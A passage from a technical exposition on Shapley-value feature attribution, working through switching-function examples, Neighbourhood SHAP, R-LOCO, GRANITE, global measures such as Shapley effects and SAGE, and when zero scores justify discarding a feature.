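In a random order of arrival, x6 comes before x1 half the time. The function is then already using x1 + x2 when x1 arrives, so x1 raises the expected output by its full 0.2. The other half of the time, x6 is absent and its replacement values are positive as often as negative, so x1 raises the expected output by only 0.1. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of the two, 0.15, or 3/4 of its value.

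The same reasoning gives 1/4 for x3, which contributes nothing if x6 has already been added and half its value if x6 has not. An unused feature outranks a used one only if its value is more than three times as large, as with 0.9 and 0.2.

The scores still add up to the correct total because the score of x6 cancels the credit that went to x3 and x4. When x6 arrives after x3, it removes whatever x3 had added. The x6 score of −0.35 is the sum of −0.225 and −0.2 for these losses, and 0.05 and 0.025 for making x1 and x2 count in full. Someone who reads all six scores together can work this out, but someone who sees only the score of x3 will probably conclude that the high value of x3 raised the output.

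The factors depend on how common each case is in the data. If x6 were positive 90% of the time, x1 would get 0.55 of its value and x3 would get 0.45. For an input in a rare region, unused features can therefore get almost as much credit as those the model uses.

A ReLU network cannot jump between two sums as this function does, but it can come as close as one likes. With s = x3 + x4 and a large number K, the expression

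$$\max(0,\; s - K\max(0, -x_6)) \;-\; \max(0,\; -s - K\max(0, -x_6))$$

equals s when x6 is positive and 0 once x6 falls below −2/K. Adding a mirrored copy for x1 + x2 gives a small ReLU network whose scores approach those in the table as K grows.

The neuron in the running example, max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1), shows the effect more simply. At (0, 0.5) its total is −0.5, so the neuron is off and its output and gradient are both 0. With the baseline (1, 0), where it outputs 1, the coalition values are 1 for the empty coalition, 0 for {1}, 1.5 for {2} and 0 for both features. The scores are −1.25 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. Both are nonzero, even though a small change to either feature would leave the output at 0, because they come entirely from the region where the neuron is on.

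### What the theorem covers

Amoukou and Brunel generalise the switching example to any function that is linear within each of several boxes, where a box is a region that limits each feature separately to an interval. They assume that the features are independent. For a feature i that sets no box's borders, their formula simplifies to

$$\phi_i = (x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]) \sum_k a_{i,k}\,\pi_k$$

Here a_{i,k} is the feature's coefficient in box k, and π_k is the probability that a random hybrid lies in that box. To draw a random hybrid, one takes a random coalition with the Shapley weights and fills in the absent features from the data. In the switching example, the two probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The formula for features that do set borders has an extra term, because adding such a feature to the coalition can move the hybrid from one box to another.

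Boxes further from the input have less influence on the attribution. Suppose a box requires two features to be positive, each is positive half the time in the data, and both are negative at the input. A feature used only in that box gets credit only when it comes before both of them in the ordering, which happens a third of the time. Even then, only a quarter of the replacement values fall in the box, so the factor is 1/12.

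Amoukou and Brunel conclude that Shapley values can give importance to a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally. In their theorem, "globally irrelevant" means only that the feature sets no borders. x3 fits this definition in the switching example, although it affects the output for half of all inputs. A feature that the model never uses, such as x5, has a coefficient of zero in every box, so the formula gives it a score of zero. The dummy property guarantees this for independent features, and marginal scores meet the same condition even when features are correlated.

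The restriction to boxes matters more for neural networks. The linear regions of a ReLU network are general polytopes with slanted sides, and in a fully connected network nearly every feature affects their borders. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to such networks, although Amoukou and Brunel present it as evidence about them. The conclusion still holds for the neuron in the running example, whose scores at (0, 0.5) come from a region that doesn't contain the input.

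### Sensitivity and contrast

Whether any of this is an error depends on what the user wants to know about the prediction. They may want to know how the output would respond to a small change in the input (sensitivity) or why it differs from some reference output (contrast). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls sensitivity methods "local" and contrast methods "global", although both explain a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same terms and recommends comparing the two kinds of method separately, because they capture different things.

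A feature can account for the difference between an output and its baseline value even when small changes to the feature don't affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, gives the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but only x can explain why the output is higher than at the baseline x = 0.

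Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make the fullest case for interpreting Shapley values as contrasts. They draw on psychological research which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), though critical of the method, also cites a review of the social sciences that found people explain things through contrasts. Merrick and Taly add that the comparison has to be relevant. To explain why software gave a student's work a B+, for example, one should compare it with work that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the work submitted.

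Splitting the references in the switching example in half shows what this means for x3. A marginal score is an average of baseline scores, so each feature's score against all the references is the average of its scores against the two halves.

| References | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.35 |
| x6 negative | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
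| x6 positive | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.7 |

When the example is compared only with inputs from its own region, its scores are those expected from x1 + x2. All the credit for x3 comes from references with positive x6, whose outputs depend on x3. An explanation of why the output is 0.3 rather than the output for one of those references must include the other region, because that region's coefficients determine the reference output.

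This defence is sound, but it does not show that x3 has to get a share. If x6 always arrived first, it would move every reference into the input's own region. On average, x1 and x2 would then score 0.2 and 0.1, and all the other features would score zero. Fixing the order this way gives an asymmetric Shapley value, and it requires knowing which feature is the switch. The ordinary Shapley value weights all orders equally, so x3 gets credit whenever it arrives before x6.

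The choice of references also matters in practice. Merrick and Taly trained a tree-based model with five features to predict whether borrowers would default, and explained why it rejected one high-income borrower with a predicted risk of 0.28. Compared with all applications, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts scored 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all scored 0.00. Compared with accepted applications, whose average risk was 0.05, those three features scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A borrower who saw only the usual scores, which use all applications as the reference, would think these three features had played no part.

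Averaging can also hide large effects of opposite sign. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but it had the largest absolute score against more than 60% of the individual references. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping the references by the scores they produce. For one person with a surprisingly low predicted chance of a high income, scores were close to zero for 55% of the references because they resembled that person. Another 4% had large capital gains, and against them the person's lack of capital gains scored −0.70, compared with −0.03 on average across all references.

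### Neighbourhood SHAP

If the trouble comes from distant references, an obvious remedy is to use nearby ones. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call this Neighbourhood SHAP. In its simplest form, each reference r gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from x:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_r d(r)\, f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})}{\sum_r d(r)}, \qquad d(r) = e^{-\|r - x\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

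The bandwidth σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The paper's main formula measures distance over the absent features only, so the weights differ between coalitions. The scores add up to the output at x minus the weighted average output of the neighbours. With a very large bandwidth, they are ordinary marginal scores, and they approach zero as the bandwidth does. Trying another bandwidth doesn't require running the network again, since only the weights change.

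Ghalebikesabi and colleagues motivate Neighbourhood SHAP with a function that equals 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. They hold x2 at 2, draw the references from a normal distribution, and vary x1. The marginal score of x1 is 3.75 for every positive value. With Neighbourhood SHAP, the score falls as x1 moves away from zero, because fewer nearby references lie on the other side of zero.

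Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues also compare Neighbourhood SHAP with fitting a linear model around x, which estimates sensitivity. When x1 was between −0.4 and 0, the linear fit gave x2 a positive score, although raising x2 lowers the output there. This happened because the fit included points from across the border, so methods that estimate slopes can mix regions too. In the *Supplementary Material*, they add that a fitted model explains the network through an intermediary that may be inaccurate, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP reports changes in the network's own expected output.

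The clearest result on real data comes from a tree-based model's prediction of bicycle rentals on an unusually warm day, for which temperature had a positive marginal score but a negative neighbourhood score. Rentals rise with temperature overall, with a correlation of 0.47, but the correlation is −0.08 among days about as warm as this one. Slightly cooler weather might therefore have increased rentals that day, though such a small correlation is weak support. Both scores are reasonable, and they concern different comparisons.

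Nearby references also produce more realistic hybrids. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell hybrids from real data, and the classifiers did significantly worse when the neighbourhood was small. This makes it harder to build a model that gives innocuous predictions only on hybrids. They tried such an attack with a model that predicted reoffending from race alone on real data and from an unrelated column when it detected a hybrid. The unrelated column had no effect on the neighbourhood scores.

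In a linear region, however, the method removes wanted scores along with unwanted ones. If all the relevant hybrids lie in one region, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the neighbours' average. In the switching example, a small neighbourhood around x contains only inputs with negative x6, so x3 and x4 correctly score zero. But the neighbours' average x1 is also very close to 0.2, its value at x, so x1 scores almost zero, as does x2. Neighbourhood SHAP cannot recover a region's coefficients from evenly spread data, because the average of a linear function around a point equals its value at that point.

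The remaining score depends on where the data are denser. On a warm day, most neighbours are cooler, so temperature's score reflects the effect of being slightly warmer than them. On a cold day with the same local slope, most neighbours are warmer and the score has the opposite sign. Because the scores shrink with the neighbourhood, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing them by their total absolute size or their standard deviation. In a region where the network is linear, this rescaling can make a feature appear important because of a tiny imbalance in the data.

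Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested the method on a neural network only once, using a convolutional network and images of the digits 3 and 8. Combined with DeepSHAP, the method concentrated the scores on pixels near the strokes of an 8. Zeroing the pixels that counted against an 8 changed the predicted odds of a 3 slightly more than with ordinary DeepSHAP, but the difference was not statistically significant. Distances between inputs become less meaningful as the number of features grows, which limits the method for images in particular. They recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths instead of relying on one.

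A related method, Smoothed SHAP, keeps the same references and averages the ordinary scores of inputs near x. It suits features that vary or that people measure imprecisely, such as body weight. For one 42-year-old in the census data, education had a negative score, but the average among similar people was positive. Such a difference is a sign that the score is unstable. Averaging doesn't make the explanation more local, because each score still uses references from the whole population.

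### R-LOCO: averaging within regions

Amoukou and Brunel give up Shapley values altogether and measure how much worse predictions become without a feature. Their method, R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates), works as follows:

1. Train one model on all the features, and one further model for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For every data point, record how much the loss increases when each feature is left out. This gives a list with one number per feature.
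3. Group the data points whose lists are similar.
4. Assign a new input to the group whose members are closest to it, and report the group's average list as the explanation.

(As printed, the rule in the last step adds up the distances instead of averaging them, which would favour groups with few members.)

In the switching example with squared error, the average list is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) for inputs with negative x6 and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) for inputs with positive x6. The lists differ only for x1 to x4, the features that x6 switches on or off, so the two groups are easier to find from the lists than from the raw inputs. The example input gets the list for negative x6, so x3 and x4 score zero.

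But these scores contain less information than Shapley values. They are the same for every input in a group, so they do not show that x1 contributes twice as much as x2 at (0.2, 0.1, …). They have no sign, and they do not add up to the output. The method trains its own models, so it needs only a fixed set of inputs and outputs. This helps if the user can't run the network, but the scores then measure how well one can predict the outputs from the remaining features. If one feature copies another, leaving out either one does not make the predictions worse, so both score zero even if the network relies on one of them.

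Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group lies entirely within one region, its scores for features that set no borders depend only on that region's linear function. The score of x6 does not follow this rule, because leaving out x6 mixes the two sums, and half of its score of 1/3 comes from x3 and x4. In a fully connected ReLU network, nearly every feature helps to set borders, so the guarantee covers few features or none.

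The method can also fail to find the regions. Amoukou and Brunel give the example x2·sgn(x1), which equals x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative. If both inputs are symmetric around zero, leaving out either feature gives a squared error of x2² in both cases, so the lists are identical. They propose adding the signed error to each list, which they say separates the two cases. But in their own example the signed error equals the output, so the inputs (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), which belong to different cases, still have the same list.

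### A test with known answers

Amoukou and Brunel compared the methods on three artificial functions with independent features. One is the linear switching example, another replaces some of its terms with squares and square roots, and the third has products of features and two switches. For each input, they measured what share of the k features active in its region were among the k features with the largest absolute scores. They left out the features that set the regions' borders. The table gives the results over 50 runs, and its last row shows the share that choosing at random among the remaining features would give.

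| Method | Linear | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| leaving features out, without groups | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| random choice | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

R-LOCO does much better than the other methods, and its remaining errors come mostly from imperfect groups. But the figure for Shapley values on the linear function is hard to believe. An unused x3 or x4 can score at most 1/4. An active feature gets 3/4 of its value, so it outranks both when its absolute value exceeds 1/3, which happens two thirds of the time. Exact Shapley values should therefore find at least 67% of the active features, and working through the remaining cases raises this to about 80%. Leaving x6 in the ranking would lower the figure, but it would still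 be above 60%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the experiment calculated or ranked the scores.

Another measurement agrees better with the formula. On the linear function, Shapley values gave each unused feature an average of 12% of the total absolute score, while R-LOCO gave each 2%. With independent features, Shapley values do credit features that are inactive at the input, but this seems to be less damaging than the table suggests.

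The test also takes the region's coefficients as the correct explanation, which assumes that an explanation should measure sensitivity. Leaving out x6 adds to this bias. In the example input, changing x6 from −0.5 to 0.5 would raise the output from 0.3 to 1.7, more than any change to x1 could. Someone who wanted to know why the output was so low would mainly need to know about x6. It has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, but this doesn't count in the Shapley values' favour because the test leaves x6 out.

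The correct answers are not known for real data, so Amoukou and Brunel set each input's highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the error grew. They used XGBoost models of diabetes and of Californian house prices. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On house prices it was best for the top three features, but a rival regional method was slightly better beyond that. These tests are somewhat biased towards R-LOCO, because it ranks features by how much the error grows without them. Neither model was a neural network, and zero is not a neutral value for every feature.

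### Regions in which explanations agree

The rival regional method belongs to a family that *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) brings into one framework. These methods keep the usual attribution formulas but restrict both the inputs and the references to a region. In the switching example, splitting the data by the sign of x6 gives the row of scores for negative references in the earlier table, (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Unlike R-LOCO, this method keeps the signs of the scores and the differences between individual inputs. Because a region can be wide, the method also gives the active features substantial scores, which Neighbourhood SHAP does not.

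GRANITE finds suitable regions by comparing what a feature contributes when it is added first with what it contributes when it is added last. If the two amounts are equal for every feature, interactions have little influence and the amounts that the Shapley value averages differ little. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is either −1 or 1 with equal chance and x1 averages zero. Here x1 contributes nothing if it is added first, because the two values of x2 cancel out, and 3·x1·x2 if it is added last. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.5·x1·x2. Once the data are split by x2, the term becomes 3·x1 in one region and −3·x1 in the other, and all three amounts are equal within each region.

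GRANITE searches for such splits with a small decision tree, one feature at a time. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with several kinds of model. For the neural network, one split reduced the disagreement between arriving first and arriving last to 26% of its original size. Two levels of splits reduced it to 10%, and three levels, which give at most eight regions, to 3%. The most useful split was between working days and other days, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

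This is better evidence for networks than the tests of R-LOCO, because it shows that a few simple regions can capture most of the interactions in at least one trained network. Those regions are much larger than the network's linear regions. The rental data, with ten columns and a strong weekly pattern, are a favourable case. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly and may need many regions when effects vary smoothly. A slanted border such as 2·x1 + x2 = 1 causes the same difficulty, because a tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate it with a staircase.

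## From single predictions to the whole model

Many users of Shapley values want one number per feature for the whole model, for example to decide which measurements a hospital can stop collecting. They can either calculate local scores for many inputs and average them, or choose a value function that describes the whole population, so that a single game gives the global scores.

### Averaging local scores

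Averaging the scores as they are doesn't work. If the features are independent, each feature's marginal scores average to zero over the population, because the population is also the reference. Most users therefore average the absolute values:

$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,|\phi_i(x)|$$

This is mean absolute SHAP. For the neuron in the running example, suppose again that x1 and x2 are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The marginal rule then gives these scores:

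| Input | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.875 | 0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| average | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| average absolute value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The scores in each row have a fixed total, as usual, but the averages in the bottom row don't. They add up to 1, although the output is on average only 0.75 from its mean, because the two scores sometimes have opposite signs.

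Mean absolute SHAP is popular in the natural sciences. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list ten examples from 2022 to 2024. In one, researchers predicted people's physiological age and used the averages to pick the top 20 of 48 variables. In another, researchers studying wastewater treatment chose the top 4 of 32 variables to examine more closely. Most of these researchers used the averages to decide which features to interpret, and were careful about removing any.

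### Shares of the variance

In 2014, Owen proposed a global game in which a coalition's value is the variance of the expected output once its features are known:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr)$$

The Shapley values of this game are called Shapley effects. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) traces them to a 2016 paper by Song and colleagues. In the opening section's global example, which was a case of this game, the neuron's Shapley effects are 0.594 for x1 and 0.094 for x2, or 86% and 14% of the variance. Mean absolute SHAP divides the credit 75% to 25%. The two differ because variance squares each contribution, so large contributions count for more.

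Engineers already used Sobol' indices to divide variance among features. A feature's first-order index is the variance it accounts for alone, and its total index is the variance that remains on average when all the other features are known. For the neuron, these are 0.5625 and 0.625 for x1, and 0.0625 and 0.125 for x2. Owen proved that a feature's Shapley effect lies between its two indices if the features are independent. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) concludes that Shapley effects are worth computing only if the two indices are far apart or the features depend on each other.

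Dependence between features is the main reason for using Shapley effects. When features are correlated, the variance no longer divides uniquely into individual and interaction effects, so Sobol' indices lose their usual interpretation, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. Shapley effects remain positive and still sum to the whole variance, so *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) recommends reading them as percentages.

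These percentages can mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses, for the same reason conditional scores can. For example, let the model be f = x1, where x1 and x2 are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ. On its own, x2 accounts for ρ² of the output's variance, so the Shapley effects are 1 − ρ²/2 for x1 and ρ²/2 for x2. With a correlation of 0.9, x2 gets about 40% of the variance although the model never uses it.

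### Shares of the gain in accuracy

Neither of these measures uses the correct answers, so neither can show whether a feature makes the predictions better. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) does use them. In the method, which comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, a coalition's value is the amount by which its features reduce the model's average loss:

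$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr], \qquad f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Here Y is the correct answer, ℓ is a loss such as the squared error, and f_∅ is the model's average output. The scores add up to the full model's improvement over always predicting that average.

Covert and colleagues designed SAGE to avoid two errors in simpler methods. Leaving out one feature at a time, as in R-LOCO, makes perfectly correlated features look useless, and testing each feature alone undervalues features that help only in combination.

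Each SAGE value is also an average of local scores, in this case the feature's Shapley values for the loss on single examples. This follows from additivity, because the average loss is an average over those examples. Calculating all the local values would take a lot of computation, so Covert and colleagues instead sample random orders of the features, as in permutation sampling, and stop once the largest standard error is small enough, for example 1% of the range of the SAGE values.

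Covert and colleagues use the conditional rule in their definition, but their algorithm fills in absent features from the marginal distribution. They acknowledge that this makes the scores depend more on the model's mechanism and less on the information in each feature. Under the definition, as with other conditional scores, a feature the model doesn't use can score above zero, which they think is sometimes desirable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts this as a defect, because most features then get some importance and the list of important features becomes unmanageably long.

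### A feature that makes the predictions worse

Suppose the correct answer is Y = X1, but a model has learned f = X1 + X2, as it might if X2 happened to correlate with Y in the training data. The two features are independent and have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The model gives the two features equal weight. At any input, their marginal scores are x1 and x2, so both have the same mean absolute SHAP value, about 0.80 if the features are normally distributed. Their Shapley effects are also equal, at 1 each.

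For SAGE with squared error, we need the loss for each coalition:

| Features known | Prediction | Average squared error | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | X1 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | X2 | 2 | −1 |
| both | X1 + X2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding X1 raises the value by 1 and adding X2 lowers it by 1, whether or not the other feature is already known. Their SAGE values are therefore +1 and −1. These sum to zero because the full model is no more accurate than always predicting 0. Fixing X2 at 0 would make every prediction correct.

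Mean absolute SHAP and Shapley effects show how much the model's output varies with a feature, and SAGE shows how much the feature improves accuracy. Someone checking whether a model relies on postcodes needs one of the first two, while someone deciding which sensors are worth paying for needs SAGE. With squared error, expanding the square shows how the measures are related:

$$v_{\text{SAGE}}(S) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_S, Y) - \mathrm{Var}(f_S)$$

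A feature's SAGE value is therefore twice its share of the covariance with the correct answer, minus its Shapley effect. X1 gets 2·1 − 1 = 1 and X2 gets 2·0 − 1 = −1.

SAGE values can be negative only if the model is imperfect. If f(x) is the expected value of Y given x, the covariance equals the variance for every coalition, and SAGE values with squared error equal Shapley effects. SAGE values should also come from data the model was not trained on. In this example's training data, X2 followed Y and would have looked useful.

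### One decomposition for local and global scores

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a function into an average, a main effect for each feature, and interaction effects for groups of features:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

Each term is the expected output when only the features in that term are known, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of those features. The neuron's average output is 0.75. The main effect of x1 is 0.75 if x1 = 1 and −0.75 if x1 = 0, and the main effect of x2 is 0.25 if x2 = 1 and −0.25 if x2 = 0. The interaction is 0.25 if the two inputs are equal and −0.25 if they differ. At (1, 1), the terms add up to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2, the neuron's output.

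Fumagalli and colleagues use this decomposition to put local and global scores into one framework. They show that the terms at x are exactly the interactions of the local game, which the Shapley value divides equally among the features involved. With independent features, the interactions of the variance game are the variances of the same terms. So if σ_S² is the variance of f_S,

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x)}{|S|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Shapley effect}_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|}$$

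At (1, 1), the Shapley value of x1 is 0.875, which is its main effect of 0.75 plus half the interaction. Its global Shapley value is 0.594, which is the main effect's variance (0.5625) plus half of the interaction's variance (0.0625). The first-order Sobol' index for x1 excludes the interaction's variance, and the total index includes all of it.

Fumagalli and colleagues also define a global game based on the loss, which gives the same scores as SAGE if it uses the conditional rule. The baseline, marginal and conditional rules each produce their own decomposition. The correspondence with variances fails when features are dependent, because the terms are then correlated and their covariances enter the interactions.

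Borgonovo and colleagues connect the two levels in another way. They use a local game whose value is the squared distance between the expected output and the average output:

$$v_x(S) = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr)^2$$

The average of a feature's Shapley values over all inputs is its Shapley effect, even if the features are dependent. We can therefore see how much each input contributes to this global score. For x2 in the running neuron, the local values are 0.53 at (1, 1), −0.22 at (1, 0) and 0.03 at each of the other two inputs. They average 0.094, and most of the positive part comes from (1, 1).

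They call such scores "glocal" because the scores explain one observation but account for variation across the whole population. By this definition, ordinary marginal SHAP scores are glocal too. Their example is a model that sets insurance premiums, where the features that matter most for one policyholder can differ from those that matter most across the portfolio. They recommend plotting the scores for many inputs before averaging them, which takes no extra computation.

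### What averaging hides

Mean absolute SHAP drops the signs of the local scores, so it can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. It can also give the same result for different models. Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The model (x1 + x2)/2 has no interaction, and raising x1 always raises its output. In the model x1·x2, raising x1 raises the output when x2 is 1 and lowers it when x2 is −1. In both models, each feature's local score is either 0.5 or −0.5, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0.5.

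The Shapley effects also give each feature half of the variance in both models, but the Sobol' indices differ between them. Each feature's first-order and total indices are both 0.25 in the additive model, while in the product they are 0 and 1. Reporting both indices alongside the Shapley effects would therefore alert readers to interactions.

An average can also hide small groups, such as the patients with the rare blood marker in the opening section. Suppose that 1% of patients have the marker and that it adds 1 to the output, while a second, independent feature raises or lowers everyone's output by 0.05. The marker ranks below the second feature by mean absolute SHAP (0.02 versus 0.05) but above it by Shapley effect (0.0099 versus 0.0025). Neither measure shows how concentrated the marker's effect is. Regional explanations keep more of this information if the regions separate such patients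 from the rest.

Global scores are also unreliable for deciding which features to remove. Sarpong and Commey warn that choosing features is a separate modelling decision, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. Correlated features provide a simple counterexample. If a table contains ten copies of a decisive column, each copy gets a tenth of the credit under the conditional rule. Keeping only features with at least 15% of the total would discard all ten.

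### A feature that matters but always scores zero

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether one can safely discard a feature if its score is exactly zero for every input in the data. They count a feature as safe to discard if any two inputs that agree on all the other features get the same output. They found that, under the marginal rule, a feature can score zero for every input in the data and still not be safe to discard.

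Their main counterexample has two features, and all its data lie on a ring. The function's output varies with both features around the ring, yet the first feature scores zero at every point on it. They found such functions by dividing the plane into a grid and using a computer to choose the output in each cell. The scores are sums of outputs multiplied by fixed weights, so choosing the outputs is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program maximised the difference in output between two cells that differ in the first feature but share the same value of the second, while keeping the first feature's scores at zero on the ring.

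A smaller ring is easy to check by hand. Suppose the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the model is f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²).

| Input | Occurs in the data | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | no | −3 | −2 | −1 |
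| (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | no | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On the data, the output always equals x1, but the mean absolute SHAP value is 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. A user who trusted these numbers would discard x1 and keep x2, and could then no longer tell (1, 0) from (−1, 0), whose outputs are 1 and −1.

The attributions are zero because the marginal rule evaluates the model on hybrids outside the data. To explain (1, 0), it combines x1 = 1 with each value of x2 in the data. Half of these hybrids are (1, 1) or (1, −1), where the output is −3, so adding x1 first lowers the expected output from 0 to −1. Adding x1 after x2 raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and the two changes cancel. The data never include the corners of the grid, so the model's outputs there can take whatever values produce this cancellation.

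These functions show that checking more data points of the same kind doesn't protect against being misled. They were designed to mislead, though, so they aren't evidence of how often trained networks behave this way.

### Why shuffled data solves the problem

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the scores become reliable on what they call the extended support, which contains every combination of values that the features take individually. For the small ring, this is all nine points in the table. They show that a feature's marginal score is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it. Since the extended support includes the real data, a feature whose scores are zero throughout the extended support can also be safely discarded on the real data.

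With two features, the proof is short. If x1 scores zero at a point, then

$$v(\{1\}) + f(x_1, x_2) = v(\varnothing) + v(\{2\})$$

If this holds at every point of the extended support, we can keep x1 fixed and average both sides over the values of x2 in the data. The average of f(x1, x2) is v({1}), so the left side becomes 2·v({1}) and the right side a constant. So v({1}) doesn't depend on x1, and by the equation above, neither does f. Zero scores on the real data alone are not enough, because the averaging combines x1 with every value of x2. For more than two features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues need a much longer proof based on Lie algebras, which are tools for studying operations whose order matters.

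Even with the theorem, a nonzero score does not prove that a feature is needed. In the small ring, x2 has nonzero scores, but x1 alone determines the output on all the real data.

In practice, one can sample from the extended support by shuffling each column of the data table separately, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. One then runs KernelSHAP with the shuffled table as both the inputs to explain and the background, and averages the absolute scores. The SHAP software needs no changes. If the small ring's four points are repeated many times, about a quarter of the shuffled rows fall on the corners, and x1 and x2 both get a mean absolute score of about 0.5.

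### From zero to nearly zero

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small ones. Suppose that the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and that a feature's mean absolute score over the shuffled data is at most ε. Then there is a function g that ignores this feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X^*) - g(X^*))^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon$$

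where X* is a random input from the shuffled distribution. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error, however far its results are from the true Shapley values.

The guarantee is weak for realistic values. With 10 features and ε = 0.001, it ensures only that the squared error is below 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 would keep the squared error at or below 0.25 without using any features. The bound improves on that only if ε is below 0.0025 with 10 features, or below 0.000025 with 100.

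The bound covers the worst case, and most features with such small scores probably matter much less than it allows. But any such bound must grow with the number of features. Suppose that each of d independent inputs is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and that the output is 1 if the number of −1s is even and 0 otherwise. The features affect the output only through one interaction among all of them, so each has a mean absolute score of 1/(2d). With 500 features, that is 0.001. If any one feature is unknown, the best prediction is always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25.

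The error is also an average over shuffled inputs, most of which may be unrealistic. If only 1% of shuffled rows resemble real data, an average squared error of 0.01 could come entirely from those rows, where the prediction would then be completely wrong. The result for scores of exactly zero doesn't have this weakness, because it holds at every point.

The error can also be measured more directly. The best g averages the output over the discarded feature's values, and its squared error is the feature's total Sobol' index on the shuffled data. To estimate this index, one can run the network twice on each shuffled row, the second time with a new random value for that feature, and take half of the average squared difference between the two outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that better methods for removing features exist, and offer their result to people who already use SHAP for this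 purpose.

### When the global question is easier to answer

Another way to find removable features is to look for the smallest set that determines the prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies such sets for classifiers with binary inputs and outputs. A set of features is sufficient for one input if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the others take. A set is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every input, so it is safe to discard the others.

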